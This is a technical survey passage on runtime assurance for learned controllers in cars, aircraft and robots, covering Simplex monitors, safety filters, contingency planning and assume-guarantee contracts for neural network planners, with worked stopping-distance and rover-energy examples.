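- Every command to the motor and brakes passes through the monitor.
- Each check finishes on time, and the fallback controller takes over within the allowed delay.
- The estimated speed and distance are within known bounds of the true values.
- The physical model covers everything the real car can do, including its weakest braking.
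- The car starts in a recoverable state.

Software design can secure the command path. In *SOTER*, the compiler generates code that enables only one controller's output at a time. Every system also starts under the fallback controller. This is safe as long as the robot starts in a state that the fallback controller can handle.

The formula accounts for bounded sensing errors by adding distance. If the distance reading can be half a metre too long, the monitor subtracts half a metre from it, so the reading must exceed 11.91 metres instead of 11.41. If the true speed can be 0.5 m/s higher than the estimate, the required distance rises by about 1.1 metres, mostly because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. An error beyond the bound can make the monitor dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention that the F-16's ground-collision system needs safeguards against a failed inertial navigation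 unit, because the system could otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Desai and colleagues assume that their drone's state estimators stay within bounds, that obstacles are static and known, and that there is no wind. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, where a learned component and a safety component cooperate. Detecting that an error has exceeded its bound while the machine runs requires further methods.

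The physical model matters even more than the sensors. If a wet road halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the required distance at ten checks a second rises from 11.41 to 21.82 metres. A monitor that always assumed a wet road would be safe but would constantly interrupt the planner on a dry one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this problem for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. They compute a set of recoverable states for each range of curvature in advance, and at run time the monitor intersects only the sets for the curvatures ahead. This region is at least as large as the intersection for all curvatures, so the planner can have more room, but the curvature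 estimate must stay correct for as long as a recovery might take.

Jäger and colleagues used a robot with a learned controller, trained to imitate demonstrations, and simple path-following rules as fallback controllers. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. In a simulation with the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough for safety. They then used a more realistic simulator, which included effects that the equations leave out, to find how far ahead the monitor must look. They report that tests on the physical robot came close to this result. The real robot's safety guarantee is therefore partly empirical, because its look-ahead comes from experiment.

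A monitor described as a separate component may still depend on the planner. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case still has to examine, including shared sensors, power, processors, memory and communication. For example, a planner that overloads a shared processor can delay the monitor's check even if it never issues an unsafe command.

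Larger machines often have several monitors, one for each level of control, and contracts then state what each level needs from the others. In a 2014 poster for the US Air Force, the engineering firm Barron Associates proposed using assume-guarantee contracts as the checks in run-time monitors. At the level that follows flight paths, for instance, the contract guarantees that the aircraft stays in safe airspace, assuming that the constraints on the inner control loops hold. The poster gives contracts for the physical levels, but for mission planning, the top level, which decides what to do next, it lists both the assumption and the guarantee as "TBD".

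### Checking the fallback plan instead of the fallback controller

The Simplex proof also needs a fallback controller verified in advance. Verifying one is easy for a car that only has to brake, but for a group of aircraft on crossing courses it may be as hard as verifying the planner. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for advance verification by checking a specific fallback plan in every cycle.

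The planner proposes one command, and the fallback controller extends it into a sequence. The monitor simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command then repeated forever. An accepted sequence replaces the one in the monitor's memory. If the monitor rejects the new sequence or takes too long to check it, the old one stays. The system then executes the next command from the stored sequence. For the car, a suitable sequence would be to accelerate for one cycle, brake to a standstill and stay there. Checking it amounts to the same 11.41-metre test as before.

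Safety again follows by induction. If the monitor starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with other safe ones, there is always a safe sequence in memory, even if both controllers are wrong. But the monitor has to be right, including the model it uses for the simulation.

Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor could trivially ensure safety by rejecting every new sequence. They therefore prove a separate transparency theorem, which corresponds to the promise the planner's contract needs, that the monitor does not intervene without cause. The theorem requires the fallback controller to find a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor to accept every safe sequence. If the fallback controller is an unverified neural network or numerical optimizer, there is no proof that it meets this requirement. Black-Box Simplex makes safety independent of the fallback controller,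 but the promise not to intervene without cause still depends on how good that controller is.

Their first study simulates robots that start on a circle and swap places with the robots opposite. The researchers limited the optimizers behind both controllers so that the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times, yet every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. In a seven-robot scenario, they replaced the single simulation with a calculation of all positions the robots could reach given sensor noise or disturbances. On a laptop, this calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds for sensor noise and 2 milliseconds for disturbances, within the control step of 0.3 seconds.

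The second study uses a detailed flight model to simulate F-16s crossing a circle through its centre. Its fallback controller is a set of neural networks that compress the tables of an existing collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. A distance under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and so disturbed their planned routes much less. With fifteen aircraft, the minimum distance was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft circled in a roundabout pattern that nobody had programmed.

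These results show that an unsafe planner and an unsafe fallback controller can form a safe system, at least in simulation. The half-foot margin with fifteen aircraft would mean little in real flight, because the monitor checked these sequences with an exact simulation that did not allow for wind or errors in the flight model. Computing speed could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose a new command every two seconds. In that time, a processor that simulated all fifteen aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead, but one processor per aircraft could cover the nearly two minutes it takes to cross the circle.

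### Altering a command as little as possible

Simplex either passes a command or discards it. A safety filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one the planner proposed. Hobbs and colleagues describe the usual method, which starts from a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is recoverable. For the car, *h* = 2*bd* − *v*² works, because the car can stop in time when *d* is at least *v*²/(2*b*). The filter lets *h* fall quickly while it is large, but less and less quickly as it approaches zero. If *u* is the acceleration, *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(*b* + *u*), and the filter requires

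−2*v*(*b* + *u*) + *kh* ≥ 0,

where the constant *k* sets how late the filter steps in.

With *k* = 1 per second and the car at 10 m/s, the filter allows the full acceleration of 2 m/s² down to a distance of 24 metres. At 20 metres the car may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 15 metres it has to brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 10 metres it has to brake fully. With *k* = 10, the filter does not restrict the planner until 11.4 metres, and then tightens the limit from full acceleration to full braking within 1.4 metres. By choosing *k*, the designer decides how early and how gently the filter intervenes. These figures assume that the filter acts continuously, so a filter that updates ten times a second needs some extra distance.

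The sources disagree about which method controls more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both on a vehicle that accelerates straight towards an obstacle. Simplex jumped between full acceleration and full braking, while the filter intervened gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further from the obstacle. Jäger and colleagues argue that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can switch a filter's constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators, and they choose Simplex partly for this reason. They rely on earlier literature for this point, though, and did not design their own evaluation to compare Simplex with a filter.

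Simplex has the same problem if it returns control to the planner too early. With the car standing 19 centimetres from the lorry, the formula permits a tenth of a second of full acceleration as long as more than 1.4 centimetres remain. A planner that kept trying to advance would edge forward until the monitor braked, then repeat this. Jäger and colleagues prevent this by returning control only once the robot is well inside a smaller region around its path. The present evidence suggests that the filter is the better choice for comfort if its sensors are steady, but Simplex needs a return rule like this one in any case.

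A filter also depends on there being a safe command and on finding it in time. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as an acceleration does, finding the closest safe command is a quadratic optimization problem that a computer can solve quickly and reliably. For other systems the search is harder and may take too long. There may also be no command that satisfies every constraint, for example when avoiding one obstacle means hitting another. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller for such cases, so a filter does not always remove the need for one.

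Some designs mix the planner's commands with the fallback controller's, changing the proportions as danger approaches. This gives smooth commands, but the average of two safe commands may not be safe. If the planner steers left around a post and the fallback controller steers right, the average goes straight into it. Jäger and colleagues' main argument against such mixtures is that they are difficult to prove safe.

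### Planners that carry an emergency trajectory

The planner can also produce the emergency trajectory as part of its plan. In each cycle, it plans the motion it intends and an escape that branches off from it and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, usually a standstill. The car carries out the next piece of the intended motion only if the escape from the end of that piece has passed a check. Otherwise it follows the escape from the previous cycle. Mehmood and colleagues cite several such planners as relatives of their own method, Black-Box Simplex. In one of them, the intended and emergency plans share their first command, as they do in Black-Box Simplex, but a purpose-built optimizer has to generate both plans. Black-Box Simplex accepts a planner and a fallback controller of any design.

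Planning the escape together with the route can prevent dangerous situations that a monitor only reacts to. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian crossing. A planner that assumes the crossing is empty might bring the car to within six metres of it at 10 m/s. If a pedestrian then steps out, no fallback controller can stop the car in time, because stopping from that speed takes ten metres. A planner that plans for both cases would reach the same point at no more than about 7.7 m/s, from which the car can stop within six metres. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners of this kind, which build a tree of possible futures whose branches share the same commands until the car can tell which future is happening. Every branch has to end in a state from which a safety controller can take over and keep the car safe indefinitely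 beyond the planning horizon.

A monitor can give similar protection if it treats the hidden crossing as an obstacle until the car has a clear view of it. This is simpler to verify, but the car then slows down for every parked van. The tree of futures allows finer choices, but its guarantee covers only the futures in the tree, so it does not cover a cyclist riding against the traffic unless a branch includes one.

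The emergency trajectory also changes the contract of a learned planner, which now has to supply a concrete escape in each cycle. The monitor can check that escape without knowing how the network produced it. If the escape is bad, the monitor rejects it and the car follows the previous escape, so the car makes less progress but stays safe. This holds only if the check is separate from the network and covers everything the other road users might do during the escape.

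## What can be promised for a planner without a full specification

A monitor can check an emergency trajectory because the requirement is clear: the car must stop without hitting anything. The requirement for the rest of the plan is much harder to write down.

### Why "plans well" is not a specification

Developers train a planner with examples of good driving or with a reward to maximize, and neither is a specification. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) gave an indoor robot 1 point for reaching its goal, took off 0.2 for a collision and 0.01 for every step, and ended each attempt at the goal, at a collision or after 500 steps. A robot that cannot find the goal loses 5 points if it wanders safely until time runs out, but only 0.21 if it drives into a wall at once. Training discounted later points, which reduces the 5-point loss to about 1, but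 hitting the wall still loses fewer points. The reward may still produce a good robot, but it does not contain the rule "never collide", and Corsi and colleagues state their safety rules separately.

The right action also depends on context. For example, a vehicle should stop at a red light but not on a level crossing. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) therefore builds a vehicle's policy from smaller policies, one for each basic road pattern, and each relies only on what the vehicle can see from its current position. The combined policy covers only the patterns that someone has described.

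Even a clear requirement such as "never collide" applies to the car's motion over time, not directly to the network, which turns one set of sensor readings into one proposal. To verify the network by itself, someone has to find a condition on single proposals that rules out a collision if it holds in every cycle. For the car behind the lorry, this condition is the stopping-distance formula. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) points out that finding such a condition is essentially the same problem as finding a loop invariant, a statement that stays true through every pass of a program's loop and is strong enough to prove the result.

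The reduction works once someone has proved a control envelope, a set of rules that says which commands are safe in which states. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) turns such an envelope into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. If a verification tool proves that the network meets this condition, the system is safe for unlimited time. But for a planner in traffic, the envelope is the missing specification.

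### A missing specification and a slow proof

Large networks are also hard to verify. Checking even a simple network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact methods are difficult to scale to deep networks and large state spaces, and instead calculates guaranteed outer bounds on the network's output. Proofs about the network and the vehicle together are often harder still. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes two ways to get them. One follows the control loop for a limited time, and the other divides the possible states into finitely many cells, which allows conclusions about unlimited time. According to Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, the approximations in the first method limit its guarantees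 to a few seconds in practice, so they cover little of a flight lasting several hours.

A faster verifier would solve the problem of checking a specification, but not the problem of finding one. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a network that doses a drug, illustrates the difference. The safety requirement was to keep the drug's concentration below a harmful level, and the researchers first needed insight to work out which property of the network would imply it. The property turned out to be linear, so checking it was routine for a network verifier, while the proof assistant Rocq handled the nonlinear model of the system.

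Nobody has found such a property for planning as a whole, but engineers can still specify parts of it.

### Promises about format, range and rate

An interface contract specifies the form and limits of the planner's output, but not whether the output is a good choice. It might require one proposal per cycle, in agreed units, with an acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s² that rises only at a limited rate. Engineers base these limits on what the neighbouring components can handle. They rarely need to prove anything about the network, because a limiter placed after it can enforce ranges and rates.

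Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, give a general method for contracts of this form. They write the assumption as linear constraints on a component's inputs and the guarantee as linear constraints on its outputs. They then use linear programming, a standard and fast optimization method, to check whether a component satisfies its contract and whether one contract refines another. In a simulated example, they used the method to prove a safety requirement for two vehicles. For a learned planner, a limiter can replace the check that the component satisfies its contract, and the refinement check still helps when engineers swap one interface for another.

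Even this modest contract can shorten the distance the monitor must require. At a steady 10 m/s with a check every half second, the monitor had to require 17.35 metres to the lorry because the planner might accelerate at 2 m/s² immediately. If a limiter lets the acceleration rise by at most 2 m/s² per second, 15.55 metres are enough. The limiter must not apply to the fallback controller, which has to be able to brake fully at once.

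In their agenda for machines with foundation models, Zheng and colleagues want interface contracts to cover more than format. A contract should also specify for neighbouring components the conditions under which the network is supposed to work, how uncertain its output is and how it signals a failure. They stress that such a contract documents the behaviour the developers intend but does not guarantee it.

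An interface contract does not require the planner's proposals to suit the situation. A planner that never moves the car satisfies it, and so does one that steers smoothly towards a pedestrian.

### Promises for part of the input space

A region contract provides information about the situation, but only for some inputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed such contracts in 2018 for the traffic-light classifier and also tried the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The experimental ACAS Xu networks choose one of five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, so they are closer to planners than an image classifier is. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and 300 hidden units.

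The researchers took 2,662,704 inputs with known correct instructions and grouped nearby inputs that had the same instruction. They then used a solver to try to prove that the network gives this instruction everywhere in the region around each group. The proof succeeded for 125 regions. For another 52, the solver proved only that the network never gives a particular wrong instruction, which may be enough if the other mistakes are harmless. Inputs outside these regions again need a run-time guard.

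In this method, the specification comes from the data, because each region must get the answer already known for its examples. City traffic has no such set of right answers, and two good drivers may act differently in the same place. Corsi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by listing forbidden actions instead of right ones. They also change the architecture so that a verifier only has to check a small network.

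Their design splits the robot's policy in two. A large module reads the camera images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. In one version, this module contains SmolVLA, a pretrained model with about 256 million parameters that turns images and language into robot actions. A small module with two layers of 32 units receives this list and a few safety measurements, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the action. One safety rule forbids driving forward if the middle laser distances are all below 20 centimetres. The rule must hold for every list of numbers the large module could send, so it covers any mistake the large module makes about the scene. The proof depends on the −1 to 1 range in the interface contract, because the verifier has to search a finite space.

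Before deployment, the verifier divides the small module's input space into a certified part, where the module obeys all the rules, and the rest. At run time, the monitor lets actions for certified inputs through without checking them. For other inputs, it checks each action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes.

| Task | Input space certified | Violations without and with the monitor | Success without and with the monitor | Steps with a replaced action |
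|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom large module | 78.9% | 1.3% / 0% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor walking robot | 82.7% | 1.6% / 0% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 0.74% |

The share of certified inputs does not predict how often the monitor intervenes. The custom indoor robot had the smallest certified share, but the monitor replaced few of its actions, because interventions depend on where the robot goes and what it proposes there. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small. That is fair for three of the tasks, but with SmolVLA, replacing about one action in ninety lowered the robot's success rate by 12 percentage points.

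On a physical robot, 77.1% of the input space was certified, with less demanding settings. In 18 runs with the monitor, the robot never collided, and the monitor was active in 7.8% of the steps. Without the monitor, the robot collided in 27.8% of the runs. It reached its goal in 61.1% of the runs with or without the monitor. Zero collisions in 18 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

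The certificate is also weaker than a proof of safety. The verifier works with samples and shows, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. This bound is on volume, and a robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often. If it spent all its time in a hundredth of the input space, the bound on violations would rise to about 40%. People wrote the rules and had to judge that a distance of 20 centimetres is enough for a robot that moves at most 6.3 centimetres per step. At that distance, neighbouring laser rays are about six centimetres apart, so they can miss a thin chair leg. The contract also doesn't guarantee that the robot will go to the right place or keep a glass away from the edge of a table, because the small module's measurements don't cover either.

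### Promises for one operating mode at a time

By dividing the task, Ivanov and colleagues obtained a promise that includes progress. They simulated a racing car 45 centimetres long on tracks made of five kinds of segment: a straight, two ordinary turns and two sharp ones. Each segment is an operating mode with its own contract. The precondition is a set of positions, headings and speeds in which the car may enter the segment, and the postcondition is a set in which it must leave.

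The proof must show that the car reaches the postcondition from every state in the precondition, within a limited time and without touching a wall. It must also show that every state in the postcondition satisfies the precondition of whichever segment comes next. By induction over the segments, the car then completes any track built from these five pieces, in any order.

The car's only sensor input is 21 laser distances. One network with two layers of 64 units handles the ordinary turns and the straights, and another of the same size handles the sharp turns. Smaller networks predict which segment the car is in. These predictions are sometimes wrong, so the proof covers the complete controller, including its errors. An algorithm found the preconditions and postconditions from simulated runs by searching for the smallest ranges consistent with what the car did. The researchers had to retry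 the procedure three or four times with different rewards before the verification succeeded. For comparison, they also trained single networks of up to 256 units per layer on a whole track, but none completed a lap safely.

Even with a complete specification and tiny networks, verifying the four turns took 4,000 separate checks and about 36,500 hours of computing time. Only about 5% of that time went into the networks. Most of it went into the car's motion and into working out which wall each laser ray would hit. The controller acts ten times a second and may notice a new segment slightly late. Ignoring this realistic detail would have reduced the total to about 210 hours.

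The algorithm found a strict precondition for the contract. The car must be in a strip eight centimetres wide on a 1.5-metre track, with its heading within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. The guarantee holds in simulation, for five known shapes, with no other cars. A road junction would be much harder to treat this way, because the state in which a car can leave it depends on what other drivers do.

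### Deriving the demand from the rest of the system

Engineers can start from what the rest of the system needs from a network, rather than from what the network can be guaranteed to do. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate this requirement without using the network itself. The result is the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network that keeps the whole system safe.

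One example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. A simple controller turns this estimate into a command to steer left, go straight or steer right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

In the coarsest version of the model, the aircraft has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings. TaxiNet can therefore give nine estimates, and the controller issues each command for three of them. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. The table shows where each command takes the aircraft, and "error" means it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

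| Position, heading | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Left, leftward | Centre, straight | Right, rightward |
| Left, leftward | error | error | Left, straight |
| Left, straight | error | Left, straight | Centre, rightward |
| Centre, rightward | Centre, straight | Right, rightward | error |
| Right, rightward | Right, straight | error | error |
| Right, straight | Centre, leftward | Right, straight | error |
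| Centre, leftward | error | Left, leftward | Centre, straight |

The algorithm derives the assumption in five steps.

1. It combines the models of the controller and the aircraft with the safety property and lets the network output anything at any time. Before this, the researchers check that the system is safe with perfect estimates, since otherwise the fault lies elsewhere.
2. It hides every event that the assumption should not mention, such as the commands inside the controller.
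3. It moves each error back to the estimate that caused it. Once TaxiNet has given a bad estimate, the controller and the aircraft carry on to the error without asking it again, so the estimate itself counts as the error.
4. If the same estimates could have led to several different states, it keeps track of all of them. An estimate is forbidden if it leads to an error from any one of these states.
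5. It places no restriction on sequences that the rest of the system can never produce. It then deletes the error state and every step into it.

The resulting assumption is a small state machine that accepts only safe sequences of estimates. For example, after an estimate that makes the controller steer right from the centre, the next estimate must make it steer left. If the assumption is defined over both the estimates and the aircraft's true position, the system is safe with a given network exactly when the network satisfies the assumption. The true position is usually unknown at run time, which is why the aircraft needs TaxiNet, so the researchers also derive a stricter assumption that uses only the estimates.

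For the coarsest version, the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99 states, and the assumption about the estimates has 7. For the finest, with 101 positions and 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The calculation took 81.5 seconds on a laptop.

The assumption stays small because it needs only one state for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. The coarsest version has seven states, one for each row of the table. In general, there are three headings for every position, minus two combinations that the aircraft can never reach, so 101 positions give 301 states. Because the aircraft starts in a known state and always responds to a command in the same way, the past estimates determine its current state. A monitor built from this assumption therefore tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, and would track the wrong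 state if a gust of wind moved the aircraft sideways.

### From perception to planning

The study concerns a perception network, but the table suggests how the method would work for a planner. A learned planner that chose the steering commands itself would face the same seven states and the same errors. Applying the method to a realistic planner would require further assumptions.

The planner's outputs would have to fall into a manageable number of groups, with every output in a group having the same effect. This is easy for three steering commands but hard for trajectories that last several seconds. The model would also have to include everything else that affects safety. Nothing else moves on the taxiway, but a road model has to include what other drivers might do. If the model allows them to do anything, they can always cause a collision, and no planner satisfies the assumption. If it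 restricts them, someone has to justify that new assumption about the world.

For a planner, the algorithm must also treat a state as an error if every proposal in it leads to an error, and repeat this until nothing changes. The remaining states are those in which the car can still be kept safe. Without this addition, the algorithm moves errors back only over steps that the network does not control. If the car is six metres from the lorry at 10 m/s, too close to stop, the derived assumption then forbids only the last proposals before the impact. This is logically correct, because a planner that has to propose something will break the assumption, but a run-time check based on it would react too late.

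The weakest assumption for safety depends on whether the model includes a monitor. If it includes a verified monitor that keeps the car safe whatever the planner proposes, the assumption is *true*, and every network satisfies it. If the model has no monitor, the assumption describes the planners that would be safe without one. An ideal monitor would never have to correct these planners, so the assumption is a sensible target for the planner's own contract. That contract must also cover progress, which the method can't do because it handles only safety properties.

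### Contracts from reachable sets

For a vehicle that moves continuously, engineers can derive the demand as a set of states. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines the forward reachable set as every state the vehicle could be in after a given time, and the backward reachable set of a target as every state from which some choice of commands leads to the target. It also defines a stricter version of the backward set, which contains only the states from which every choice leads there. If the target is a collision, the vehicle must stay out of this stricter set. For the car at 10 m/s, which brakes at 5 m/s², the set includes all distances below ten metres. Such sets take a lot of computation for complex systems, which has limited their use in automated driving.

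*Counterexample-Guided Safety Contracts for Autonomous Driving* (DeCastro, Liebenwein et al., 2018) uses reachable sets to write contracts for driving in traffic. An optimizer searches for a situation in which the car would collide. The method treats this counterexample as an obstacle, computes everything the car can do while avoiding it, and searches again. The final reachable set becomes a design requirement for the car's controller. The contracts also include the rules of the road, which makes it possible to study how relaxing a traffic rule would affect safety. Liebenwein's thesis, *Contract-based safety verification for autonomous driving* (2018), extends the method to large road networks. It divides them into local pieces, connects the pieces with assume-guarantee contracts, and includes experiments on the streets of Manhattan.

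These contracts cover continuous motion and other traffic, which the taxiway model leaves out. However, their guarantee depends on probabilistic models of how other drivers behave, and a gradient-based optimizer can miss a counterexample. The state-machine method examines every behavior in its model, so its answer is exact for that model. For a planner in traffic, the reachable sets seem the better starting point, because leaving out the other cars is a worse error than approximating their behavior.

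### If the derived condition is too large or too strict

Neither method guarantees a useful result, because a derived assumption may be too large for anyone to read or too strict for any network to meet. The 301 states for the taxiway are reassuring only because the modelled aircraft responds predictably. If its response varied, the algorithm would have to track sets of possible states, and *n* states have 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect this growth to be a problem and suggest grouping outputs that have the same effect.

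Strictness is the more serious problem. Suppose the aircraft might start either at the left edge heading leftward or at the right edge heading rightward. It has to steer right in the first case and left in the second, so no estimate is safe in both, and the assumption excludes every network. Even when some networks satisfy the assumption, the one being used may not. The researchers measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and calculated how likely the network is to break the assumption. This probability approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis longer, though it grows more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

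Local specifications make the assumption easier to read. The algorithm extracts one for each state in which some estimates lead to an error, which gives six for the coarsest model. For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and heading rightward by more than 11.66 degrees, the estimate must be one of the three that make the controller steer left. TaxiNet's estimate of the position or the heading may be wrong, as long as the command is right. Based on the paper's error rates, TaxiNet outputs the correct combination in only 31% of such cases but meets the specification in 74%. A network that meets every local specification also satisfies the whole assumption, and developers can test each specification with single labelled images. Boeing, the industrial partner, uses the local specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

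Engineers can also check the assumption at run time instead of proving it for the network. The monitor stops the aircraft as soon as an estimate violates the assumption. The researchers confirmed with a model checker that the combined system never violates the two safety properties. But the monitor would interrupt often. With the listed error rates, it would stop about 8% of runs within the first two estimates. The check preserves safety, but the difficulty is now ensuring that the aircraft makes progress.

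The remaining possibility is to train the network to meet the condition. Instead of demanding the exact position for every image, developers could accept any estimate that satisfies the local specification, which leaves the network more freedom. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it. *Vancomycert* describes a method of this type, which adds the required property to the training loss and includes examples close to the limits. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) places such training between two extremes: training a network without any requirements and checking it from outside, and using an architecture that makes violations impossible. Training towards a requirement makes violations rarer, but someone still has to verify the finished network or keep a monitor.

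Mitsch sketches a framework that combines these steps. Engineers write a partial specification that lists either situations without the right actions or actions without the situations in which they are safe. Other tools fill the gaps, either by calculating when an action is safe or by analysing what the network does. Because that analysis describes what the network does rather than what it should do, a theorem prover then checks whether the completed rules keep the system safe. If they do not, the counterexamples show where to retrain the network or where a monitor has to take over. The monitor can measure how far each proposal is from becoming unsafe, so it also supplies part of the reward. A planner trained this way should need fewer interventions. To encourage progress, Mitsch proposes rewarding the planner for approaching its goal faster than a proof requires, but lists this as an open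 challenge.

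## A rover verified component by component

Engineers can avoid specifying a planner by attaching the contract to a larger unit containing the planner, a fallback controller and the switch that chooses between them. Phan and colleagues did this for a small two-wheeled rover, in a design they call the Component-Based Simplex Architecture. The simulated rover must visit a list of targets without running out of power or hitting an obstacle. It has no map and discovers a power station only by passing within ten centimetres of it.

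### Three components and two switches

The control software has three layers. Mission planning chooses the next target every 0.2 seconds. Navigation turns the target into a forward speed and a turning rate every 0.1 seconds, and records the rover's position and heading each time. The inner loop sets the wheel speeds every 0.05 seconds. The model treats the inner loop and the physical rover as one component, which also supplies the sensor readings.

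Mission planning and navigation each contain an unverified controller, a fallback controller and a switch that works as it does in the single-monitor Simplex loop. Mission planning's unverified controller picks the next target on the list, and its fallback picks the last power station the rover passed. Navigation's unverified controller drives to whatever target it receives, and its fallback retraces the recorded route to the station.

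The planner is uncertified but not learned. In the experiment it takes targets from a fixed list, and the program that drives to them comes from an online robotics course. The proof that the battery lasts would be the same for a neural network, because it relies only on the most energy the unverified controllers can make the rover use in one planning period. The motors set that limit whatever commands they receive. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues later let a neural network drive a similar simulated rover, with a single switch and a fallback that begins by braking. The switch intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs.

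A single switch around the whole control system would also work in principle, but it would have to handle every combination of active controllers. With *n* pairs of controllers there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, or 1,024 for ten pairs. Contracts let the designer work out each switch separately, using only what the other components guarantee.

### The three contracts

In the contracts, *B* is the charge left in the battery and *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle. *FE* is the energy the rover has used since it passed the last power station, and *BE* is the energy it would need to retrace its route to that station. *E* is the total energy needed to get back, which is *BE* plus the energy for a half-turn if the rover has not turned round yet. The variable *ctlr* is BC when mission planning's fallback is active and AC otherwise.

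| Component | Reads | Writes | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | Position, battery level, last station, recorded route | Target, *ctlr* | If *ctlr* = BC, then *BE* ≤ (1 + ε)*FE* | *B* > *E* |
| Navigation | Target, *ctlr*, position, speeds, obstacle distances | Desired speeds, recorded route | *A*<sub>P</sub> | *d* > 0, and if *ctlr* = BC, then *BE* ≤ (1 + ε)*FE* |
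| Inner loop and rover | Desired speeds | Position, battery level, last station, speeds, obstacle distances | Nothing | *A*<sub>P</sub> |

*A*<sub>P</sub> is a list of properties of the rover: its speeds stay within known limits, it can stop or change speed instantly, it starts at a power station, and its power consumption depends only on how fast the wheels turn. The third contract has no assumption, but nobody has proved its guarantee. Phan and colleagues take it as given that the rover satisfies *A*<sub>P</sub>. The proof of collision freedom also needs facts about obstacles, such as that they stand still, but none of the three contracts includes them. Anyone reusing the contracts for another robot would have to check those facts separately.

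The constant ε allows for errors in retracing the route, and its size depends on how navigation's fallback works. The simplest fallback would replay the recorded speeds in reverse, but small errors would add up. Another would turn the rover towards each recorded point and drive it straight there. This is robust but slow, and the rover could hit something by cutting corners it had originally driven around. The chosen fallback calculates, for each recorded point, the speed and turning rate that bring the rover closest to it in one step. Its errors stay bounded, and without errors it reproduces the original path exactly.

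### When the rover has to turn back

At each decision, mission planning has to know whether the rover can afford one more period of driving forward. In the worst case, it needs enough charge for four things:

- *E*<sub>MP</sub>, the most energy it can use in the next period;
- *E*<sub>180</sub>, the half-turn before it starts back;
- *BE*<sub>MP</sub>, retracing the stretch it covers in that period;
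- (1 + ε)*FE*, retracing the rest of the route to the station.

The rover therefore turns back as soon as

*B* ≤ *E*<sub>MP</sub> + *E*<sub>180</sub> + *BE*<sub>MP</sub> + (1 + ε)*FE*.

In the experiment, the battery holds 100 units, *E*<sub>MP</sub> and *BE*<sub>MP</sub> are both 2.032 units, *E*<sub>180</sub> is 1.524 and ε is zero, so the condition becomes *B* ≤ 5.588 + *FE*. The nonzero constants correspond to 0.508 units per clock tick of 0.05 seconds. A planning period has four ticks, which gives 2.032. A half-turn at the top turning rate takes about a seventh of a second, which rounds up to three ticks and gives 1.524.

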